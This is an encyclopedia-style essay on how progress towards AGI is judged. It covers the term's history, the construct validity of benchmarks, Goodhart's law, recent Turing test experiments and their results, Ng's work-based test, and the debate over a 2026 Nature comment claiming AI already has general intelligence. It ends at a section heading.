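# How to judge progress towards AGI: Turing tests, capability benchmarks and the maturity of society

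## What AGI means and what a measure of it could measure

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad ability across many kinds of task, usually judged against human ability. An AGI would do most of the intellectual work that people do, including jobs its designers never had in mind, whereas a chess program only plays chess. Several leading AI companies have said they intend to build an AGI, but neither they nor researchers agree on where the threshold lies, so there is no accepted test. Proposals include conversations with human judges, puzzles, exams and counts of the jobs a machine can do. Some writers would rather judge the companies, governments and publics that have to live with AGI.

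### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about war that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a conference on molecular manufacturing. Gubrud feared that self-replicating factories or fully automated weapons production would push rival states into an arms race that none of them could safely lose. By AGI he meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can replace a person in almost any industrial or military operation, such as running a mine or planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious or work like a brain.

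The phrase did not catch on at the time. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing about ambitious AI projects. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, "Real AI" seemed too controversial, so he emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel had rejected "strong AI", partly because philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. The new phrase also recalled the "g factor", the general ability that many psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

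Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024) that the first people to use the term AGI were frustrated with projects such as Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could do nothing else. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research at the time, heard the term as an insult to everyone with more limited goals, and she points out that some of that narrow work later helped the field advance. The subject was also slightly disreputable. Ben Goertzel recalls in Muehlhauser's interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that a 2006 workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, showed him how many researchers had been hiding their interest to protect their reputations. An annual conference began in 2008.

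Companies then adopted the term. OpenAI's 2018 charter made AGI the company's mission and defined it by economically valuable work. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI, and in April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion more from investors. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) lists AGI among the stated aims of both deals. The Microsoft partnership also made AGI a contract term. According to leaked documents, OpenAI could declare AGI once it reached $100 billion in profits, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on that declaration. Fletcher and Khan (2026) observe in *Pathways to AGI* that such a clause changes what both companies have reason to say, even when the technology stays the same. It may reward delay, or vagueness about what a model can do. Elon Musk has argued in his lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4, a 2023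 model, was already a form of AGI.

By September 2026, when OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived or was close, the mainstream press was covering the debate over whether it had. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the field reached AGI years ago by some older definitions, but that today's systems still lack faculties that other definitions treat as essential.

More test results will not necessarily end this kind of disagreement. In 2023 Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, and a public argument followed. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the two sides largely agreed on what the model had done and disagreed on whether it amounted to general intelligence. That seems right about the dispute over the term, but it leaves out a dispute about facts. Mitchell objects that exam scores do not distinguish a model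 that repeats its training material from one that can adapt to something new, and evidence can help show which of these a model is doing.

### Breadth and level

Some of the confusion comes from treating a system's level of performance and its breadth, the range of tasks it can attempt, as one quantity. A pocket calculator is far better than any human at arithmetic and useless for everything else. An early large language model, a program that learned to predict the next word in a text, could attempt a poem, a summary or an explanation of tax law, but it wrote clumsily.

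Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, concludes from this that AGI arrived with the first language models, because the "G" stands for "general". Anyone who expects an AGI to work at the standard of a human expert will reject that conclusion, even if they agree with him on all the facts about the models. METR's *AGI*, a short 2025 briefing by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses an expert-level standard, requiring AGI to automate the vast majority of non-physical work, including complex projects that last months.

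In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind turned the distinction into a grid that separates narrow systems from general ones and grades their performance from "Emerging" to "Superhuman". They placed the chatbots of that time at "Emerging AGI", roughly the level of an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The grid makes claims easier to compare, but it did not come with a test. Scientific American reported that the researchers did not specify which tasks to use, or how many a system must manage to count as general. Fletcher and Khan note that the companies' definitions would fit a comparison with the best person at each task, with someone picked at random, or with an average over all of humanity, which are very different standards.

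### The machine, the economy and society

One way to measure progress towards AGI is to test the machine itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a measure that scores AI systems on ten domains of human intelligence, such as memory and reasoning, taken from a psychological theory. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. These scores describe a model under test conditions and do not depend on whether anyone uses it.

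Other measures look at how AI affects work and the economy. One of the definitions METR collects ties AGI to growth of 10 percent a year in world output. Such growth would be hard to miss, but it also depends on things other than the machine, such as how fast firms adopt it, what the law allows, and whether there is enough electricity. A very capable system could therefore exist for years before growth rose. The essay *agi (disambiguation)* includes among its historical definitions an "employment test" proposed by Nils Nilsson, one of the pioneers of AI. This test also refers to work, but it measures what machines are able to do, as the fraction of human jobs they could do acceptably.

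A measure of progress towards AGI can also assess the society that builds and governs AI. Most of *Nanotechnology and International Security* is about that society. Gubrud spent a few paragraphs on what AGI would be, and far more on whether sovereign states with separate armies could avoid war when it arrived. He thought they would need arms control with intrusive inspection and an unprecedented degree of cooperation. Measuring progress by that standard would mean examining treaties and inspection rights rather than testing computers. The modern quantitative counterpart is the readiness index, a score that combines several indicators of how well prepared a country or institution is for AI. It reflects the view that the maturity of institutions matters more than the date on which a machine reaches some threshold.

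### Describing and deciding

People also want measures for different purposes. A scientist may want to describe a system, including whether it is generally intelligent and whether it is more so than last year's. A company board or a regulator has to decide whether to build, release or restrict a system, and even a good description may not settle that decision.

Suppose a laboratory has two AI systems. One does a wide range of office work as well as a competent clerk. The other can only find and exploit flaws in software, but does so better than any human expert. A test of generality would correctly rank the first far above the second. A government that used this ranking to decide which system to keep off the market would restrict the first, although the second is probably more dangerous.

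The $100 billion profit threshold has the opposite defect. It is nearly useless as a description of a machine, because profit depends on prices, costs and competitors, and a narrow product could earn that much. Two companies can still use it to settle who owns what, once they have agreed how to count the profit.

The difference matters for law because some government strategies and policies refer to AGI by name. Mitchell told Scientific American that changing the definition could change how those policies apply. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, thinks no single regulation can fit all the definitions in use. Legislators can avoid the problem by naming the specific ability that worries them, but then the rule doesn't depend on whether anything is AGI.

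### Construct validity

Intelligence is what social scientists call a construct, a theoretical quantity that researchers have to infer from indicators because they can't measure it directly, as they can height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the abilities of AI models the same way. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure.

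If a school mathematics exam sets its questions in long passages of difficult English, a pupil who is good at mathematics but reads English badly will get a low mark, so the mark is partly a measure of reading. One way to detect this is to compare how different exams rank the same pupils. If the exam measures mathematics, its ranking should agree closely with those of other mathematics exams (convergent validity) and less closely with that of a reading exam (discriminant validity).

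Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, made this comparison for AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and, after dropping eight for technical reasons, compared the rankings. The rankings from "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks agreed with each other about as well as the rankings within each group did, so the two labels do not correspond to any clear difference in the scores. A well-known test of social bias agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of bias. In one of its questions, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that one cannot tell. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced or may reason badly. The method of scoring also mattered, since whether two benchmarks shared a format predicted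 their agreement better than whether they shared a concept.

These results are consistent with AI having some general ability. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a single dominant dimension of ability, something like a g factor for models, could produce the same high correlations, because a model that was good at one thing would tend to be good at most others. Rankings would also agree if the tests shared a flaw that favoured the same models, and correlation alone cannot tell us which explanation is right.

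Benchmark designers often give readers little help in judging what their tests measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of the articles that defined what they were measuring, 47.8 percent used a contested definition, and only 53.4 percent of all the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. The review gives the example of the AIME, a mathematics exam that pupils sit without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. This does pupils no harm, but when researchers reuse the questions to test a language model, a high score does not predict how the model will cope with larger numbers.

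### Goodhart's law

A test that is valid when written can become less valid through use. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people aim at it. The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

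Around 1970, schools in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, hired contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, with payment based on each pupil's gains on an achievement test. An outside evaluator found that the contractors were teaching the answers to questions from the final test. The contractors replied that the agreed goal had been to raise scores on that test. They may have been right about the agreement, but the scores no longer showed what the children knew.

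AI developers work under similar pressure, because high scores attract customers and investors. A benchmark can also lose its value without anyone intending to cheat. Bean and colleagues found that more than a third of the benchmarks they reviewed reused material from human exams or earlier benchmarks. This reuse makes it more likely that the questions, and perhaps the answers, are already in the text a model learned from. Measures of institutions are no safer, because a government that wants a higher place in a readiness ranking can publish a national AI strategy much faster than it can train inspectors.

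## The Turing test

In the Turing test, a person exchanges typed messages with hidden partners and tries to tell the machine from the human. It is a behavioural test, which means it measures intelligence by what a system says or does, not by how it works inside. One reason researchers still run it is that judges can make up questions on the spot, so the questions can't leak into training data beforehand, as benchmark questions do.

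### Turing's imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Richard Glover explains in The Skeptic's *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose* that Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too open to interpretation to be useful, so he replaced it with a game. In the first version, an interrogator puts written questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. The pass mark therefore depends on how often a man succeeds in the same deception.

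Turing varied the game in his paper, and scholars still argue about which version he meant. In *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, Gonçalves (2025) argues that the variety was deliberate, because Turing was running a thought experiment and adapting it to his critics. Until 1949, Turing had accepted chess as a test of machine intelligence. He moved to language because Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi dismissed chess as rule-following, and critics like them held that no machine would master language. Jefferson had also imagined putting a mechanical turtle beside a live one, and expected the comparison to expose the fake. Gonçalves reads the man-woman game as a reply to this comparison.

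Turing also predicted in the paper that by about the year 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure was a forecast, not the criterion for passing the test. However, people often treat it as the pass mark, which would mean that a machine only has to fool 30 percent of its judges. In 2014, for example, the organisers of an event in London announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy, had passed because it fooled a third of the judges.

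### Weizenbaum's version

Gonçalves blames much of the test's poor reputation on Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. ELIZA followed a short script of psychotherapist's phrases and understood nothing. Weizenbaum wanted to know how simple a program could be and still appear intelligent, and in 1966 he called his experiment a "striking form of Turing's test". The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot competition that began in the early 1990s, took a similar approach. A program called PC Therapist won the first three contests. In 1995 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, urged Hugh Loebner to revoke his "stupid prize".

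According to Gonçalves, Turing had in mind a machine that learns and that would acquire human failings through its education, without special coaching. In a 1951 lecture, Turing said that arranging a machine's experiences so that it grew into a form fixed in advance would be "a gross form of cheating". Gonçalves concludes that a machine built specifically to pass the test does not qualify.

That claim goes a little further than the 1950 paper supports. Turing considered an interrogator who sets arithmetic problems, hoping the machine will give itself away by its accuracy, and he answered that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes. This is a trick to fool the judge, and Turing did not seem to mind it. Gonçalves has a stronger case about the contests, which rewarded programs for exploiting careless judges and gave little evidence of whether a machine could learn a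 language.

### The three-party experiment

Most early tests of large language models used a simpler game with a single partner. *Who are you?* reports that in the largest, more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot, and identified bots correctly only 60 percent of the time. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), participants had five minutes with one partner. They judged GPT-4 to be human in 54 percent of conversations, ELIZA in 22 percent and real humans in 67 percent. The weakness of this design is that judges can call every partner human, or none, depending on how trusting they are.

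In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) made the interrogator choose between a human and a machine. They recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person played eight games, four as the interrogator and four as the human "witness" being questioned. The interrogator talked to both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages over 4.2 minutes. The software delayed the machines' replies according to their length, so that speed would not give them away.

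Four systems played the machine: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and its older GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA. Before each conversation, a language model received one of two prompts, or sets of written instructions. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave background such as recent news. The persona prompt also described a character to play, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen the persona prompt after testing five prompts on seven models, so the results show what a model can do with a carefully selected prompt.

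ELIZA was a control. A machine passes if interrogators cannot identify the human more often than chance, so interrogators who click at random would let any machine pass. If they can spot ELIZA, they are at least paying attention. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
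| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Both newer models passed in both groups with the persona prompt, but with the basic prompt they failed among the undergraduates, whose shared campus knowledge may have helped them. The 30 percent that people often take for Turing's pass mark is a low threshold, since ELIZA reached 27 percent among the Prolific workers.

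### What 73 percent means

Every game had one human and one machine, so interrogators who could not tell them apart would judge the machine to be the human about half the time. Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 185 of 254 games, or 73 percent.

Taken literally, then, 73 percent means that GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from the people it played against. Something in its messages set it apart, and interrogators mistook this for a sign of humanity. Someone who reversed every verdict would have been right 73 percent of the time. Jones and Bergen accept that the result could count as a failure in one sense, but reply that people differ in the same way. If two humans competed to be judged human, one might regularly win because of a livelier manner, and nobody would conclude that the other was a machine.

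The figure also doesn't show that GPT-4.5 is more human than a human. Interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of how people and AI write, and those ideas can be wrong. Some judged ELIZA to be the human because they found it sarcastic, or because they did not think an AI would be so rude. GPT-4.5 also had instructions to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, while the human witnesses had no instructions about what sort of person to be. Jones and Bergen suggest that the humans might have done as well with the same instructions.

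The lower rows of the table show that the test has poor construct validity as a measure of intelligence. GPT-4o could write computer code and explain calculus, but it did no better than ELIZA, a script from the 1960s. GPT-4.5's score doubled when the prompt changed, although the model was the same.

The questions asked help to explain this. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. When they gave reasons for a verdict, they mostly mentioned style and the flow of the conversation. Verdicts that cited a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most often correct. The machine was mostly competing with people at small talk, though Jones and Bergen are right that simple tricks alone cannot produce a pass, because the machine has to look more human than half of the real people it meets.

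They also defend the persona prompt, arguing that every program needs instructions of some kind and that without any the model would admit to being an AI. Turing's remark about coaching still applies, though. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how to do so.

### Longer tests and another language

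*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that conversations longer than five minutes help judges identify the machine. Its proposed "Enhanced Turing Test" also includes a quiz beforehand and bonus payments. Jones and Bergen tested the effect of length by repeating their experiment with 205 new Prolific workers and a fixed fifteen minutes per game. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 percent of games, LLaMa in 56 percent and ELIZA in 17 percent.

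Both models passed again, but the results do not show whether longer conversations help interrogators identify the machine. The drop from 73 to 59 percent could come from the longer conversation or from the change of model. LLaMa allows a cleaner comparison. Among Prolific workers, its rate fell from 65 percent at five minutes to 56 percent at fifteen, but with about 150 games in each condition, a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

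Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran the test in Finnish. They expected the machine to fail because models are trained on far less Finnish than English, and because everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. They also had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own role prompt from the description of the experiment that the human players received. It did this well enough to cast doubt on Bergen's remark, at least for this newer model. In 36 games lasting between 30 and 100 minutes, 17 judges identified the human, 16 chose the machine and 3 were undecided.

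The machine passed by the preregistered criterion, because the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. However, a sample of 36 is small for this claim. On a scale from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), the judges scored 0.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −0.3 to 0.36. At the upper end, judges would be right about twice as often as they are wrong. The study also had no weak chatbot as a control. The findings about the judges' methods are more informative. Judges who looked for slang, missing commas and colloquial word forms did worse than chance, because the machine could produce all of these. Questions about memories and feelings, or about the known limits of language models, worked somewhat better.

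### The Kurzweil-Kapor bet

No computer has yet attempted a much harder version of the test. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The stake is $20,000, which goes to a charity of the winner's choice. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three humans by text, spending two hours with each candidate, for 24 hours in total. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the three humans. A committee that includes Kapor or his nominee picks the judges.

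Two hours with a prepared and suspicious judge is a harder test than eight messages with a student. But with only three judges, a machine could pass by luck. A machine with a 30 percent chance of fooling each judge independently would fool two or more about 22 percent of the time, and the rules allow several sessions before the deadline. The ranking condition makes a lucky pass less likely but does not rule it out.

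Kurzweil did not claim that Eugene Goostman had won him the bet. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he found the chatbot lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass. Nobody has announced a winner since. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, answering Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), have given Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning.

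### Block's table of answers

All these versions assume that behaviour alone is enough to judge intelligence, which the philosopher Ned Block disputed in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Suppose that programmers write down and store every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would pass a one-hour test, since an intelligent person has judged each reply sensible. Yet the machine only looks up replies, and the intelligence they show is that of the programmers. Block concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its answers, which no behavioural test can observe directly.

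The usual reply is that nobody could build the table. Suppose that each of the interrogator's messages is ten words long and that each word could be any of only eight. That allows 8<sup>10</sup>, or about a billion, different messages. In the five-minute games the interrogator sent about four messages per conversation, so the table would need a reply for each of some 10<sup>36</sup> sequences. In the fifteen-minute games the interrogator sent about eleven, which gives 10<sup>99</sup> sequences, while the observable universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, so it cannot be storing whole conversations on that scale.

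Block knew that his machine was impossible in practice and did not think it mattered. He seems to be right that an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition of intelligence as the ability to converse sensibly. But most people who run Turing tests want evidence of intelligence rather than a definition, and for evidence the size of the table of stored conversations matters a great deal, as the computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). Any machine small enough to exist must work out most of its replies from something more compact than a list of conversations. This leaves open how well it works them out. A model can recombine familiar phrases and patterns without storing whole conversations, and small talk gives it plenty of opportunity to do so.

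### Ng's test of work

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which the AI does not have to pretend to be human. The judge sets several days of work for a candidate, either an AI or a skilled professional, who has a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom. For example, the judge might train the candidate as a call centre operator, then have it take calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as the skilled human.

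Ng's version of the test would measure abilities that a chat does not, including whether a system can learn a job from instruction, use feedback, and keep working for days. It also removes the reward for faking human weakness. Ng recalls that programs in the Loebner contests needed to imitate typing errors to fool the judges. He keeps what he regards as the original test's main strength, a judge who can choose any task and does not reveal it in advance, so developers cannot tune their systems to a published set of questions. Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to test whether an AI can make money is similarly practical.

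Ng's outline doesn't specify how many jobs a system must be able to do to count as general. An AI that passed the test on call centre work would have shown that it can do that job, but it might fail if the judge then chose bookkeeping or patent law. Using several judges and many tasks would be fairer, but each trial takes days and needs a skilled professional for comparison. Ng would be content to see every system fail, because he thinks companies have created hype about AGI by quietly adopting less demanding definitions, and that failures would reduce it.

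### A Turing test between machines

*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of the test without humans. An agent is any program that exchanges messages in turns. Agent B talks to a hidden partner and judges whether it is another copy of B or a different agent, A, instructed to imitate B. Each case is equally likely. A passes against B, written A ≥ B, if B's chance of judging correctly is at most 1/2 + ε, where ε is a small margin above guessing. A may be able to imitate B even when B cannot imitate A.

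Nine language models played 2,160 games, and each received a score that averages its success as imitator and as judge. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 0.77 and the small Ministral 8B last with 0.45. The ranking matches the Artificial Analysis index, which combines conventional benchmarks, except that two pairs of neighbours are swapped. So among machines, skill at this game seems to follow general capability, whereas with human judges GPT-4o tied with ELIZA. This may be partly because the machine judges asked different questions. They asked about mathematics, science, code, facts or similar topics in about 63 percent of the games analysed, although most games also included questions about style or identity.

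Unlike Turing's test, this one can compare two machines without using human behaviour as the standard, and in principle it still works when both are better than any human judge. Longer conversations helped the strong judges. In a small follow-up, Claude Opus 4.6 detected Gemini's imitation of it 40 percent of the time after one turn and 90 percent after three or more.

The symbol ≥ overstates what the test shows, because nearly any model can pass against B if B is a poor judge. GPT-5.4 was the best imitator of the nine models, but it judged correctly only 55 percent of the time. As a result, the other models, including plainly weaker ones, came within five points on average of matching it by this definition. A clever imitator can also fail for a trivial reason. Mitropolsky and colleagues give the example of a judge that asks for a password known only to its own copies. Letting the imitator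 question a copy of its target beforehand solves this problem. It also made Gemini's imitation of Claude Opus almost undetectable, but it made some other imitations worse.

### What a pass establishes

When a model passes the Turing test with human judges, it shows that ordinary people cannot reliably tell it from a person in a text conversation of a few minutes, which matters whatever one thinks about intelligence. Jones and Bergen use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "counterfeit people" for systems that can stand in for a stranger online, a customer service agent or a romantic partner without the other person knowing. A pass also answers the critics who told Turing that machines would never master language.

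The Turing test is much weaker as evidence of AGI. Chen and colleagues, who argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AI already has general intelligence, cite Turing-level conversation as support. This is some evidence, since a machine with no grasp of language would fail. But the published tests seldom involve difficult reasoning, and none checks whether the machine can learn a new trade or finish a week's work. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes an article in *Science* that rejects imitating or replacing people as the standard for judging AI.

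Failing the Turing test is even weaker evidence than passing it, because a machine can fail by answering too fast, knowing too much, or admitting that it is a machine.

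## The 2026 argument in Nature that AI already has general intelligence

In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. They argue that, by reasonable standards, large language models already have general intelligence. Chen is a philosopher, Belkin studies the theory of machine learning, Bergen is a linguist and computer scientist, and Danks works on the ethics and policy of AI. Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests with Jones. The four use those tests as only one piece of evidence among many, which makes their case stronger than one based on a Turing test alone.

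### The argument

Chen and colleagues hold that general intelligence is a matter of having enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability. Johnson, in the University of California's account of the essay, explains breadth as ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means strong performance within those domains. Clear cases show how much is enough, since humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

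1. A system with enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability is generally intelligent, and individual humans show how much is enough.
2. We infer this ability in people from what they say and do, and we should treat machines the same way.
3. Today's language models perform well enough, across enough domains, to convince us if they were people.
4. The usual objections demand something that general intelligence does not require, or that people lack too.
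5. Therefore today's language models are generally intelligent.

Chen and colleagues list four things general intelligence does not require. It does not have to be perfect, because experts make mistakes too. It does not have to cover everything, because no person can do every cognitive task or move eight arms independently, as an octopus can. It does not have to work like a human mind. It does not have to be superhuman, because then no human would have it. All four points seem right, and they rule out some careless dismissals, such as the idea that a model can't be intelligent if it miscounts the letters in a word.

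The evidence for general intelligence is divided into three tiers. The Turing-test tier covers school exams, adequate conversation and simple reasoning. According to ZDNet Korea, the expert tier includes gold-medal scores in international olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, writing and debugging complex code, and fluency in dozens of languages. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries and consistently beating the best experts in several fields. Chen and colleagues wrote that models had reached the first two tiers, and that the third should not be required because hardly any human would reach it.

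### Inferring intelligence from behaviour

The argument relies heavily on comparing AI with people. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site, quotes Chen and colleagues' point that we don't look inside other people's heads to check that they understand. In the discussion below the post, the philosopher Tim Maudlin repeated the case of the giant look-up table, which Block had used against the Turing test. He added that when we judge other people by their behaviour, we also know that they have human brains and are probably not reading the answers from a phone. Similarly, shoppers can recognise fruit at a glance, but they should look more closely if they learn that someone has been making convincing fakes.

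Maudlin is right that the same behaviour can be weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine than in a person, which is a reason to ask for more evidence from machines, or a different kind. For example, researchers can try to trace the computations inside a model. Maudlin also holds that no output, however good, could be enough by itself to show that a machine is intelligent. Like Block's original argument, that may be right about what intelligence is, but it is a poor way to judge real machines.

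In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that humans and language models are not comparable black boxes. We don't fully understand how human minds work, whereas engineers built language models to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Vannacci thinks this known mechanism explains the models' behaviour without intelligence. He would accept that a system is AGI only if there were evidence that its known mechanism could not fully account for what it does.

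No computer could meet that condition, because everything a computer does follows from its mechanism. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, people would fail it too. "It predicts the next token" also explains very little. It describes what the training rewarded, but not how a model finds a mistake in a proof, just as natural selection does not explain how a person does long division.

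### Parrots, world models, bodies and learning

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections. One is that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", which recombines patterns from its training text without understanding them and must therefore fail on truly new problems. They reply that models have solved unpublished mathematics problems, and that training on code improves their reasoning in other areas. They also complain that critics admit each success and then predict failure at the next step.

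In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a thread on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, several readers objected that language models can interpolate, or fill in cases between those they have seen, but cannot extrapolate beyond them. One saw no evidence that models could produce original proofs, and no reason to expect it. Another replied that the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation means little when data have very many dimensions.

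It is hard to say what "only interpolating" would rule out, because when examples have many measurements, nearly every new one falls outside the range of the old ones on at least one measurement. Suppose a model has seen 1,000 random examples, each described by a set of independent measurements. A new example will fall within the range already seen on any one measurement with probability 999/1001, or 99.8 percent. The chance that it does so on all of 1,000 measurements is (999/1001)<sup>1000</sup>, about 13.5 percent. With 10,000 measurements, it is about one in 500 million.

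If the parrot objection is a prediction that models will fail on new problems, it is wrong, because AI systems have since proved theorems that nobody had proved before. The claim that models lack understanding may still be true, but its supporters then need to say what evidence would count against it.

Another objection is that language models lack a world model, an internal representation of how the physical environment works. Chen and colleagues answer that a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. A current model can predict, for example, that a glass dropped on a tiled floor will break and a pillow will not.

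This is a weak example, because the training text must contain many broken glasses. A reader on Leiter Reports gave a better one: models drew a convincing possum but labelled its body parts more or less at random, so that "ear" might point to a foot. Another reader thought this was an engineering problem, caused by developers adding vision to language models as an afterthought, and expected it to disappear within one to three years. Chen and colleagues are right that models have a lot of usable knowledge about how things behave, but their definition of a world model is too broad, because Block's table of stored conversations would also meet it. Researchers can investigate whether a model uses a systematic representation to produce its answers, and the thread cites published evidence on both sides.

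Chen and colleagues reject the objection that intelligence needs a body, arguing that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio. They add that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. The alien is the better example, because Hawking had a body and had learned about the world with it before he fell ill. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, pointed out that many who insist on a body care about feedback from an environment, which the reply does not address. An expert panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (2025), similarly argues that agents that only read text or watch video cannot learn how to act, whereas embodied agents can test their ideas about causes. But the panel concedes that a body is not strictly necessary for this. A program can also get feedback by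 running code and reading the error messages.

Daniel Story found a more serious problem with the reply. Chen and colleagues start from the common idea that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Some of those tasks involve controlling a body, such as catching a ball or threading a needle. Language models fail at these tasks, and excluding them would make the definition narrower than the one Chen and colleagues started with.

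The reply to the objection about learning is the least convincing of the four. The objection is that children learn a word from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took one year. The two are equally good at chess, but most of us would think the fast learner was more intelligent and would do better at an unfamiliar game.

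Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole internet. He would expect it to be more compact than a person, to have read far less, and to learn and reason much better. That is too strict a requirement for AGI, since no human could meet it. A fairer standard would require a machine to learn about as efficiently as a person does, and Chen and colleagues' chess example gives no reason to drop this standard. Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, says in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* that models have no good way to update what they know after a failure. He would not call a system AGI until it could work its way out of difficulties.

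### A missing definition and a pile of tests

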